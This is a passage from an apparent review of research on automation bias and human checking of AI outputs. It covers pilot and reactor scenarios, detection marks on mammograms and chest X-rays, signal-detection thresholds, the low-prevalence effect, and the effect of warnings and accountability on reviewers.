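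In one scenario, a pilot hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer recommends turning off engine 1, while the gauges indicate that engine 2 is failing. Seventy students each chose between the two engines 18 times, once for each combination of three reliability levels for the computer, the same three for the gauges, and a near or far airport. The two lower levels were 50% and 80%, and the study's report gives the highest as 90% in some places and 99% in others.

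Skitka scored each choice +1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if they followed the gauges. Because the reliabilities were balanced, a student with no preference for either source should average zero, and the average across all students was 0.01. Students mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer.

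An average near zero could hide a group that always favours computers and another that always distrusts them. The individual averages did cluster around two values, −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took as a sign of important differences between people. A simpler explanation also produces exactly these values. The two sources were equally reliable in 6 of the 18 choices, and each was more reliable than the other in 6. A student who always follows the more reliable source, and sides with the computer whenever there is a tie, follows the computer 12 times and the gauges 6 times. Their average is

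(12 − 6) / 18 = 0.33.

A student who breaks ties in favour of the gauges gets −0.33, so the two clusters may consist largely of people who habitually broke ties the same way and never discounted better evidence.

The other scenarios involved a car with a possible oil problem (69 students) and a nuclear reactor that might be overheating (61 students). Averages were again close to zero, at −0.01 and 0.04. In both scenarios, though, one source recommended acting while the other implied that nothing was wrong, and students tended to favour action. In the reactor study, students whose computer recommended a shutdown averaged 0.36, meaning they followed it in 68% of their choices. When the gauges pointed to a shutdown instead, students followed the gauges 69% of the time. In the car study, students no longer favoured stopping if the driver would have to stop in a dangerous neighbourhood.

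In the flight experiments, the aid's directives consistently recommended an action, while the gauges generally implied a different action or none. Some of the commission errors could therefore reflect a preference for acting over not acting. That preference cannot explain the errors on the life-support system, where a student who rejected the aid's diagnosis still had to order a repair.

Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors usually fail to check the other information, rather than checking and then discounting it. The scenarios support the claim about discounting better than the claim about failing to check. They made sure that students had understood both sources, so students could neither skip the information nor look at it inattentively. Either behavior could therefore have caused the errors in the simulator, and Manzey's students later showed both.

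The scenarios also gave people more help than most real tasks would. Radiologists typically aren't told that the AI is right 80% of the time on images like the one they are reading and that they themselves are right 90% of the time. The contrary evidence was also unambiguous, as it was on the life-support system, where only one of 11 students knowingly followed the aid against the readings. A person who sees a faint shadow on a mammogram could more easily find it inconclusive and go with the AI's answer.

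### Marks on medical images

Medical images let researchers study attention when the evidence is less clear. Computer-aided detection systems mark suspicious areas on a scan for a radiologist to inspect. Radiologists often make errors of attention even without these marks. *Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes misses in which the radiologist never examined the affected area from those in which they examined it but didn't recognise the disease. A mark could reduce both kinds of miss in the area it surrounds and increase them elsewhere.

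Moher and colleagues measured this trade-off by asking 163 people to look for a T among rotated Ls on a grainy background that imitated a scan of breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle on every display with a T. The circle surrounded the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other, and otherwise surrounded an L. Both groups also saw a circle on half of the displays without a T. The researchers did not tell anyone how accurate the circles were.

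| Share of Ts found | No circles | Circles usually right | Circles usually wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle on the T | – | 89% | 84% |
| Circle on an L | – | 42% | 62% |
| All displays with a T | 63% | 78% | 67% |

The more accurate circles marked 75 of every 100 Ts. People with these circles found about 67 of the 75 circled Ts, while people without circles would have found about 47 of them. They found about 10 of the 25 uncircled Ts, compared with about 16 for people without circles. The circles helped people find more Ts overall but made the uncircled ones harder to find.

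Inaccurate circles did not have this effect, although they were just as conspicuous, so distraction alone does not explain the misses. People seem to have learned from experience how far to rely on the circles, and those with more accurate circles put less effort into searching elsewhere. Improving a detection system could therefore make its users worse at finding what it still misses.

Moher and colleagues inferred this from people's answers, without tracking their eye movements. They describe an earlier experiment by Drew and others in which people looked at less of the display when it contained marks. Those people were also more likely to miss a target elsewhere when a mark highlighted the wrong item.

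In recent studies, marks on an image consistently attract radiologists' eyes, but findings about how they view the rest of the image conflict. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a multicentre mammography study by Gommers and others. With AI support, radiologists in that study looked at less of the breast overall, but they spent longer looking at lesions and made more accurate diagnoses, so looking at less of an image is not always a failure.

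Matsumoto and colleagues found the opposite pattern on chest X-rays. Three radiologists read 180 images, 120 of which showed a single lump in the lung. In one session, boxes correctly marked 96 of the 120 lumps, and 24 images had a box in the wrong place. The radiologists believed an AI had drawn the boxes and knew the display was supposed to be right about 80% of the time. At least two weeks later, they read the same images without boxes.

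On the 96 images with a correct box, the radiologists looked at the lump an average of 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes, and kept looking at it for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the lump fast and verifying it thoroughly.

The order of the sessions may explain part of this pattern. The session with boxes always came first, and radiologists may have read faster and searched less in the second one, which could account for the longer reading times and wider coverage with boxes. Order does not explain well why they reached the lumps sooner with boxes, since familiarity with the images should have helped them in the later session.

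The main gaze analysis excluded the 24 lumps that had no box, but the researchers reported how accurately the radiologists read the images containing them. Half of those images had a box in the wrong place. Converting the published percentages into counts gives these totals.

| Unmarked lumps found, out of 24 | Session with boxes | Session without boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 17 | 14 |
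| Radiologist 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Radiologist 3 | 13 | 11 |

Two of the radiologists found slightly more unmarked lumps in the session with boxes than in the session without them. Radiologist 2 found only 2 with boxes, compared with 16 without, and missed all 12 unmarked lumps on images with a misplaced box. Radiologist 2 agreed with the display 94.6% of the time, compared with 71.4% and 77.4% for the others, and performed almost exactly as well as the boxes did. The order of the sessions is unlikely to explain Radiologist 2's difference between sessions, because the radiologists received no feedback that could have helped them improve.

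An average over the three readers would show a moderate loss, from 41 lumps to 32 out of 72, which matches none of their individual results. The UK screening readers in Sánchez's review, who found fewer of the unflagged cancers when they had AI prompts, may also have differed widely from one another. Matsumoto and colleagues studied only three readers, so they cannot show how common readers like Radiologist 2 are.

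These tasks also contain far more targets than real screening. Two thirds of the chest X-rays contained a lump, so the radiologists had good reason to keep looking. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), cancer typically appears in fewer than 1% of screening cases, and people miss a large proportion of rare targets even without any marks. Someone who has seen hundreds of normal scans in a row has less reason to search the areas that the AI left unmarked.

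### What gaze cannot show

Eye tracking records where a person's eyes point, which is only a rough guide to what they notice. Matsumoto and colleagues divided the lungs into a grid and counted a square as covered if the gaze passed over or near it. A lump would therefore count as covered if a radiologist's eyes swept across it on the way to a box, even if the radiologist didn't notice it. People can also notice things from the corner of their eye.

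The time spent looking at a spot is ambiguous too. A radiologist who looks at a marked lump for an extra second could be testing the AI's suggestion or looking for features that would justify agreeing with it. Gaze recordings of programmers checking an AI agent's work have the same limitation.

Researchers need other measurements alongside gaze to tell these apart. When Manzey asked students what the readings had shown, it became clear that some had not taken them in, or had not retained them. Recording a person's answer before the AI's suggestion appears would show whether they changed their mind. However, questioning people about what they saw may make them more attentive next time, and asking for an answer first changes the task.

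Gaze data alone can mislead, as Radiologist 2's results show. On images with a correct box, this radiologist looked at the lump sooner and for longer than in the session without boxes, and covered a median of 53% of the lungs instead of 47%. By each of these measures, the boxes improved the radiologist's search, but in the same session the radiologist found only 2 of the 24 lumps that the boxes missed.

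## How a recommendation shifts the amount of evidence people demand

After looking at the evidence, a person still has to decide whether it is strong enough to act on. Two radiologists can see the same faint shadow equally well, yet one calls it a tumour and the other wants more proof. A recommendation might change how much proof a person wants without changing what they see, and neither gaze recordings nor accuracy scores would reveal this change.

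### Two questions in one

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support*, Miller (2023) argues that a person who decides with an AI's help makes two judgements. One is about the world, such as whether a mole is a melanoma, and the other is about the tool, such as whether the AI's reasoning is sound in this case.

A dermatologist diagnoses the mole by looking at its shape and colour and asking how it has changed, but to judge the AI's answer, they need to know how the AI reached it. Miller points out that if the AI gives no reasons, the dermatologist has only their own expertise and general information such as the AI's accuracy rate. That rate is the same for every patient, so it can't show which answers are wrong.

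When an AI recommends an answer, such as "melanoma", deciding to trust it also settles the diagnosis. A dermatologist can then feel satisfied after finding a few features that fit melanoma, even though the same features might fit another disease equally well. Miller calls this fixation, which means searching for evidence about one hypothesis without considering others. Explanations can make fixation worse, because they usually give reasons for the AI's answer and against the alternatives.

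Miller would prefer a tool that shows evidence for and against any diagnosis the person wants to consider, without recommending one. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. This partly weakens his case, since an AI's recommendation could serve as that first conclusion if people tried to refute it.

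Miller argues for the design but does not test it. He acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach probably takes more mental effort. He intends it for medium- or high-stakes decisions, where the person has time to explore the options.

### Separating ability from threshold

Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure whether a recommendation changes how well people tell wrong outputs from right ones or how much evidence they need before rejecting one. Suppose a reviewer feels some doubt about every AI output. Wrong outputs usually cause more doubt than right ones, but some errors look plausible and some correct answers look odd. The reviewer rejects an output when their doubt passes a certain level, called the evidence threshold.

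The reviewer's decisions give two rates. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, or 1 minus over-reliance. The false alarm rate, *F*, is another name for under-reliance, the share of right outputs rejected. The standard version of the theory assumes that doubt about right outputs and doubt about wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. Then

d′ = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

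c = −0.5[Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)].

Z converts a share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so Z(50%) is 0, Z(84%) is about 1 and Z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. A reviewer with a higher d′ tells wrong outputs from right ones more easily. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the curves. When c is positive, the reviewer needs more evidence of an error before rejecting an output.

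Two hypothetical reviewers both have a d′ of 1.9, but one has a threshold (*c*) of 0.70 and the other has a threshold of 1.15. Rearranging the formulas gives Z(*H*) = d′/2 − c and Z(*F*) = −d′/2 − c. For the first reviewer, Z(*H*) is 0.25 and Z(*F*) is −1.65, so the hit rate is about 60% and the false-alarm rate about 5%. For the second, Z(*H*) is −0.20 and Z(*F*) is −2.10, so the rates are about 42% and 2%. The table shows what happens if each checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

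| | c = 0.70 | c = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, out of 100 | 60 | 42 |
| Right outputs rejected, out of 900 | 45 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 92.6% |

The second reviewer lets 18 more errors through, yet is just as able to recognise errors and scores higher on accuracy. If the second reviewer had caught 42% of the errors but still rejected 5% of the correct outputs, d′ would have been about 1.45, indicating a lower ability to recognise errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that audit recommendations, points out that the two causes call for different remedies. A reviewer with low sensitivity needs better evidence or more skill, while one with a high threshold needs a reason to reject on less evidence.

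The best threshold depends on the share of outputs that are wrong (*p*) and on how many times worse a missed error is than a needless rejection (*k*). The total cost of mistakes is lowest when

c = ln[(1 − *p*)/(*pk*)] / d′.

With 10% errors, and with a missed error and a wrongly rejected output equally bad (*k* = 1), this gives 1.16, almost exactly the second reviewer's threshold. The first reviewer's threshold is best when *k* is about 2.4. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a wrong rejection, the best threshold is close to zero. At that threshold, a reviewer with the same sensitivity would catch about 84% of errors and reject about 19% of correct outputs. Both reviewers would then demand too much evidence before rejecting an output.

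Real checkers can be less sensitive than these imaginary ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated how much they agreed with an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. If a low rating counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and rejected 10% of the correct assessments. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7. The threshold matches the first reviewer's, so the lower catch rate comes from lower sensitivity. However, the threshold depends partly on which ratings the researchers chose to count as rejections.

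*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using the theory to study human oversight in general. It argues that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and the tendency to report errors. For example, a shorter time limit might make errors harder to recognise, whereas an instruction to report anything doubtful might lower the threshold for reporting them.

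Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, so someone has to choose a standard of fairness before counting hits and false alarms. Suppose a hiring tool recommends fewer women than men but is equally accurate for both. A reviewer who objects has caught an error if fairness means equal selection rates, but has raised a false alarm if it means equal accuracy.

### The word-puzzle experiment

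Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether recommendations shift the threshold. They analysed the answers of 290 people in the UK who solved word puzzles online. Each puzzle showed 16 words, and participants judged whether a particular theme was present. The puzzles included misleading words. In such a puzzle, "Mars" and "Mercury" might suggest planets when one belongs with chocolate bars and the other with rock singers.

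Each participant did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's answers came from GPT-4, and the researchers arranged for 70% of them to be right. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five designs, which differed only in the help shown on screen.

| Help on screen | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | – |
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
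| Recommendation with tools to explore other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not statistically significant) |

All three designs with a recommendation lowered the threshold for saying that a theme was present. The shift was largest with the explanation, which fits Miller's view that explanations persuade. Tools for exploring other interpretations did not bring the threshold back to where it was without AI, so offering alternatives next to a recommendation may not be enough.

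Participants who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their thresholds between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. Those without AI and those without a recommendation did not. Benk and Miller suggest that people save effort by adapting their strategy to the help they have.

The designs did not differ reliably in accuracy or sensitivity. Participants without a recommendation took the longest, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. That difference would add more than an hour a day for someone reviewing 200 items. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), however, Le, Miller and colleagues found better accuracy with a design that withheld the recommendation, along with slightly more under-reliance.

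The minus signs in Benk and Miller's results are easy to misread because a lower c means something different there than in the example of the two reviewers. In that example, the signal is "the AI output is wrong", so a reviewer with a lower c rejects more outputs. Benk and Miller's signal is "a theme is present", so people with a lower c say "present" on weaker evidence, whatever the AI recommends. Someone with a d′ of 1 and a c of 1.16, the baseline in Benk and Miller's statistical model, would say "present" for about 25% of the puzzles with the theme and 5% of those without it. If c fell by 0.34, those shares would rise to about 37% and 9%, so the person would find more real themes and also accept more false ones.

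The experiment therefore does not show that people accepted more wrong advice. When the AI wrongly said that a theme was absent, someone with a lower threshold for saying "present" would have been more likely to disagree with it. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would have to separately score the puzzles the AI got wrong.

A lower threshold can also be a reasonable response to advice rather than a bias. The participants started out reluctant to say "present". If the AI recommended "present" more often than they chose it, anyone who gave its advice some weight would have chosen it more often too. Advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time is evidence, so it makes sense for people to demand less evidence of their own when it recommends "present" and more when it recommends "absent". The contingent criterion model describes this behaviour by giving each person one threshold for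 when the aid recommends "present" and another for when it recommends "absent". It is one of seven models that *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* compared with the performance of people using a 93% reliable aid. A single average threshold, like the one Benk and Miller report, can't show whether people responded sensibly to each recommendation.

The benefit of withholding the recommendation is also uncertain. The threshold fell by 0.09 without a recommendation and by 0.19 with only a recommendation. The gap of 0.10 is small relative to the standard error of 0.06 on each figure, so the experiment does not clearly show that the two designs differ. Ten puzzles per phase also give only a rough measure of each person's threshold, because one different answer can change a hit rate considerably.

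Benk and Miller found that people with more task knowledge had higher sensitivity but similar thresholds, and they conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices. However, all the participants were lay people solving puzzles. The finding also concerns where the threshold sits in general, but to show equal susceptibility, the researchers would have to compare how far a recommendation moved it in each group. They acknowledge that the results need replication with larger samples, experts and other kinds of explanation.

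### When people demand too much evidence from the AI

In other experiments, people were too reluctant to follow advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it contradicted a person's answer, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% if it was wrong.

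Berger and colleagues define the signal as "the AI's advice is right", so a hit means following good advice and a positive c means reluctance to follow advice. Putting the two average rates into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6. People could barely tell good advice from bad, and they demanded strong evidence before giving up their own answer. This reluctance made them less accurate, because the AI was right in roughly three out of five disagreements.

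These results are compatible with Benk and Miller's because the two analyses measure different thresholds. In some of the datasets, including those on deepfakes and rearrest, people also answered before seeing the AI's answer, so they had a position to defend. Berger and colleagues' rates cover only disagreements, so they leave out cases in which a person and the AI made the same mistake. The two sets of results do not both fit a general rule that people demand too little evidence.

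### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. In the first experiment on it, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists similar findings for mammograms, airport baggage and road hazards.

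People seem to miss more targets when targets are rare mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 1–30% of trials contained a target with searches in which 40–60% did. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were 1.80 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect. Sensitivity did not change reliably, and the effect did not differ reliably between professionals and novices.

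The true effect may be smaller than reported, because small studies found larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers publish mainly striking results. Caruso and colleagues also lacked the data to include more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, show that adding more people does not necessarily solve the problem. They reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person recognises a rare cancerous cell with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, a majority of three recognises it with probability

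*q*³ + 3*q*²(1 − *q*).

This is lower than *q* whenever *q* is below 50%. Voting makes a crowd more reliable only if its members are usually right, and here they were usually wrong about the cells that mattered.

If the rare target is an error in an AI's output, the low-prevalence effect predicts that reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. Part of that drop would be sensible. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.9 and considers a missed error ten times as bad as a needless rejection. By the formula for the best threshold, this reviewer should catch about 84% of errors when 10% of outputs are wrong, but only about 40% when 1% are wrong. When errors are that rare, most doubtful outputs are right, so rejecting all of them wastes a lot of good work. Continuing to catch 84% would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 110 times as bad as a needless rejection. An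 organisation that wants its reviewers to stay this suspicious has to tell them how bad a missed error is, because they can't infer it from the outputs.

This prediction depends on what reviewers learn about the error rate, not on tiredness or on attention fading during a long session. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Reviewers of AI output rarely get such immediate feedback, so these experiments may overstate the effect on them.

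Without feedback, the threshold can even move the other way. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories and began to include more doubtful items in one category as it became rarer. A reviewer who almost never sees a serious error might start rejecting outputs for harmless oddities. But Epping and colleagues' students received no feedback during the main part of the experiment and still missed half of the rare cells. They had been told what share of the cells was cancerous, so telling reviewers that an AI is 99% accurate could have a similar effect.

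Few of these experiments involved checking an AI's work, so applying their results to AI errors is an inference. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, makes this inference and argues that checking could become more expensive as AI becomes more accurate. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

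A reviewer can miss a larger share of errors and still let fewer through. With Wolfe's figures, a reviewer of 10,000 outputs would miss 350 errors if half of the outputs were wrong, but only 30 if 1% were. The improvement in the AI outweighs the decline in checking, though growth in the number of outputs can reverse this. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because AI helps people develop more products. Even if better screening halves its error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful products than before.

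## How wording, instructions and the cost of disagreeing change acceptance

Making one answer more work than the other can change how much evidence a reviewer demands. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, accepting the AI's figure on the emissions screen took one click. Half of the 2,784 workers could also reject it with just a click, while the other half had to find the correct figure and type it in as well.

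The researchers varied two other features independently of this one, which gave eight groups. The AI's first three figures were either all right or all wrong, and half the workers could earn a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. Every worker answered the same question, "Is this correct?", so the experiment didn't test the effect of asking a different question. The results cover the last seven tables, in which four of the AI's figures were wrong.

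### When disagreeing takes more work

Workers who had to supply the right value rejected fewer of both the wrong and the right figures than workers who only had to click. They were slightly more accurate, at 68% compared with 66%. In regression models that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, they still rejected fewer figures overall and fewer right ones, but accuracy no longer differed.

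In the abstract of the version published in Harvard Data Science Review in April 2026, Beck and colleagues report that workers who had to type a value accepted wrong suggestions more often, but they leave out the drop in false rejections. This omission makes the extra step sound worse than it was.

Whether the trade is a good one depends on how common errors are and how much they matter. Suppose the extra step raises over-reliance by *x* percentage points and lowers under-reliance by *y*. With four wrong figures and three right ones,

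change in accuracy = (3*y* − 4*x*) / 7.

Accuracy therefore stays the same if under-reliance falls by 4 points for every 3 points that over-reliance rises. At that ratio, the extra step did harm in the experiment if a missed error is at all worse than a needless rejection. But if only 10% of figures were wrong and the two rates shifted in the same way, the step would do harm only if a missed error were more than 12 times as bad as a needless rejection. The step might therefore suit an organisation checking routine data but not a hospital.

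Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in rejections to workers saving effort. They compare this to survey respondents learning to avoid answers that bring follow-up questions. Searching for the right value may also have changed some workers' minds. They may have wrongly suspected the AI's figure and then found that no other figure fit, or rightly suspected it but given in when they couldn't find the true value. It's impossible to tell from the answers alone whether workers accepted figures for these reasons or to avoid typing.

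Beck and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by having one group judge the figures and another correct the ones flagged as wrong, but they did not test this. If searching for a better value prevented some false rejections, people who only judge the figures would lose that benefit.

### Which errors the workers caught

Effort was only part of the problem, because some errors were much harder to recognise than others.

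| Error in the AI's figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Number that breaks the rules at the foot of the screen | 31% |

A worker can catch a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but to catch a figure that breaks the rules, they have to know the rules, for example that a value covering only some of a company's sites does not count. Workers made the opposite mistake with a table from BlackBerry, rejecting an AI figure that was right. Only 21% judged it correctly, which required knowing the difference between two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity.

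Lack of knowledge may be one reason the bonus had no clear effect, since money doesn't help someone who misunderstands the rules. The bonus was also small. One worker in ten received it, so it added an average of 7.5 pence per worker to a payment of £1.95.

The AI's early errors had no clear effect either. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, students who had seen the aid fail at the start were much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. Beck and colleagues do not report telling workers which of the first three figures were wrong, and workers who missed those errors would have had no bad experience to learn from.

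Attitudes to AI made more difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six survey questions about AI and automation. Those with a more negative view caught more of the errors but also rejected more of the correct figures. Overall, they were more accurate. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did.

The mix of tables favoured sceptics, though. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so rejecting everything would have been more accurate than accepting everything. If only one figure in ten had been wrong, the sceptics' extra false rejections could have outweighed the extra errors they caught. The researchers also didn't assign people's attitudes, so sceptics may have done better for some other reason, such as being more careful readers. This evidence is therefore weak support for choosing reviewers who dislike AI.

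### Checking as a trade-off

The effect of the extra typing fits a more general account of why people accept wrong output. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is a strategic choice, not an unavoidable flaw in how people think. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks an error. People weigh the effort, risk and benefit of each option, often without being aware of it, and pick the one that seems most worthwhile.

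The account is verbal, but a simplified formula shows how it works. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the chance that a check reveals an error, *b* what a missed error costs the person checking, *r* the cost of rejecting an output, and *e* the effort of a check. Leaving aside false rejections, checking is worthwhile for that person when

*p* × *h* × (*b* − *r*) > *e*.

Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong, a check reveals 80% of errors, a missed error costs the reviewer £5, and a check takes effort worth £0.30. If rejecting is free, checking saves the reviewer £0.40 on average, so it is worthwhile. If rejecting takes work worth £1.50, the average saving falls to £0.28 and checking is no longer worthwhile. Even if rejecting is free, checking is not worthwhile if only 5% of outputs are wrong, or if the reviewer would recognise only 31% of errors, as with the rule-breaking figures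 in the emissions tables. The cost of a missed error, *b*, is the reviewer's own, and may be far smaller than the cost to the patient or customer affected.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use the account to explain why AI explanations had generally failed to reduce over-reliance. In one earlier experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed ingredients whose calories they would have to estimate and add up. Neither explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier, so people had little reason to check.

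The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On an easy maze, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, those with an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations reduced over-reliance more when they were easier to understand. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced it, which suggests that the bonus in the emissions experiment was too small, too hard to win, or aimed at mistakes that effort could not fix.

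This kind of account can become circular, because researchers can make any behaviour look worthwhile by guessing the person's costs afterwards. The last study partly answers this objection by measuring how much money an explanation was worth to people. People valued an explanation more when it was easy to follow and when the maze was hard, as the account predicts.

Manzey's life-support experiments are harder to explain by the effort of checking. Most of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it. They may still have saved effort by not thinking about what they read. If so, making evidence easier to open would not be enough, because the hard step is understanding it. Mazes also differ from most professional work because anyone can verify the answer by tracing the route, whereas a radiologist has no such direct way to check whether a faint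 shadow is a tumour.

Links to sources are a practical way to reduce the effort of checking. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, describe work by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether it was right or wrong. Clickable sources supported reliance on right answers and discouraged acceptance of wrong ones. This roughly fits the trade-off, because a source lets people test a claim, while an explanation may only make it more persuasive. Language models sometimes fabricate sources, however, and the benefit is lost when a reader does not open a fabricated one.

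### Warnings about errors and reminders of responsibility

If people check when they expect it to be worthwhile, telling them that the AI makes mistakes or reminding them that they are responsible for the result should make them check more. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tried both in *Check the box!* with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who used a recruitment dashboard.

For each of two jobs, the dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to pick the best five. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title. The first screen showed only the ratings and a few keywords, so participants had to open the applicants' pages to discover the mistakes. From there, they could also open a transcript of each applicant's conversation with a chatbot about their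 personality.

All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that an AI had produced the ratings, that such systems might make errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. This group also read that they were required to verify the ratings, were responsible for the choice, and would later answer questions about their reasoning.

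| Average per participant | Basic description | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed applicant pages visited, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on chatbot transcripts, second job | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The warning increased some kinds of checking but did not significantly improve people's choices. One reason is that the task was easy. People who had read only the basic description already chose more than four of the five best applicants, which left little room for improvement.

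The evidence of extra checking is also weaker than it looks. Kupfer and colleagues compared the groups on nine measures for each job, and the warned group scored significantly higher than the basic group on four of the eighteen. Three of those four concern the chatbot transcripts for the second job, where participants could not discover the dashboard's mistakes. For the first job, warned participants visited more detailed pages but spent an average of 121 seconds on the applicants' overview pages, compared with 234 seconds for the basic group. The study found no significant overall difference in time, but the averages suggest that warned participants may have shifted their checking to different pages without doing much more of it.

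Across all the groups, participants who spent more time on the applicants' pages, clicked more and viewed more pages made more correct choices, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. Making someone check more may not help them as much. The careful participants may have checked more and chosen better because they understood the job requirements, and a warning does not give people that understanding.

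Warned participants also rated their own decisions higher than unwarned participants did, at 4.26 out of 5 compared with 3.72. Two of the four questions behind this rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings without checking, so part of the difference reflects their belief that they had checked. An organisation that judged the warning by asking its staff would still have overestimated its effect.

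The responsibility text did not significantly change participants' checking or choices. Participants who read it were more likely to agree that they had checked the ratings because they felt responsible under data protection law, but their click logs show no reliable increase in checking. Both texts called for verification, so a general duty to verify was apparently not enough. The other text's effect came from either its mention of likely errors or its more specific instruction to check all relevant information. The experiment didn't test these separately, so it can't show which.

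Kupfer and colleagues suggest that responsibility improves performance when people have to answer for how they decide, but not when they have to answer for the outcome. This fits their own experiment poorly, because participants read that they should expect questions about their reasoning. They also suggest, more convincingly, that people in an experiment already expect someone to evaluate them, so a paragraph about responsibility adds little.

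Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which relying on the automation could lead to omission and commission errors. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern afterwards and had not controlled for other differences between the pilots. Feeling accountable may make pilots check more, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

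Accountability does seem to have reduced automation bias in at least one experiment, a flight simulation cited by Kupfer and colleagues in which people were made responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Kupfer and colleagues also report that students in Skitka's follow-up experiment did better after training about automation bias. Holding people to account for a specific part of the job may focus their attention on it, whereas people given a sentence about legal responsibility have to work out what to do differently.

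### Telling people to ignore an aid

The strength of a warning's wording also matters, at least for marks on medical images. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, ran three experiments in which people without medical training searched mammograms for abnormal masses, with red boxes marking some suspicious areas. Each experiment had 40 participants. Half read about the benefits of the boxes and half about their drawbacks.

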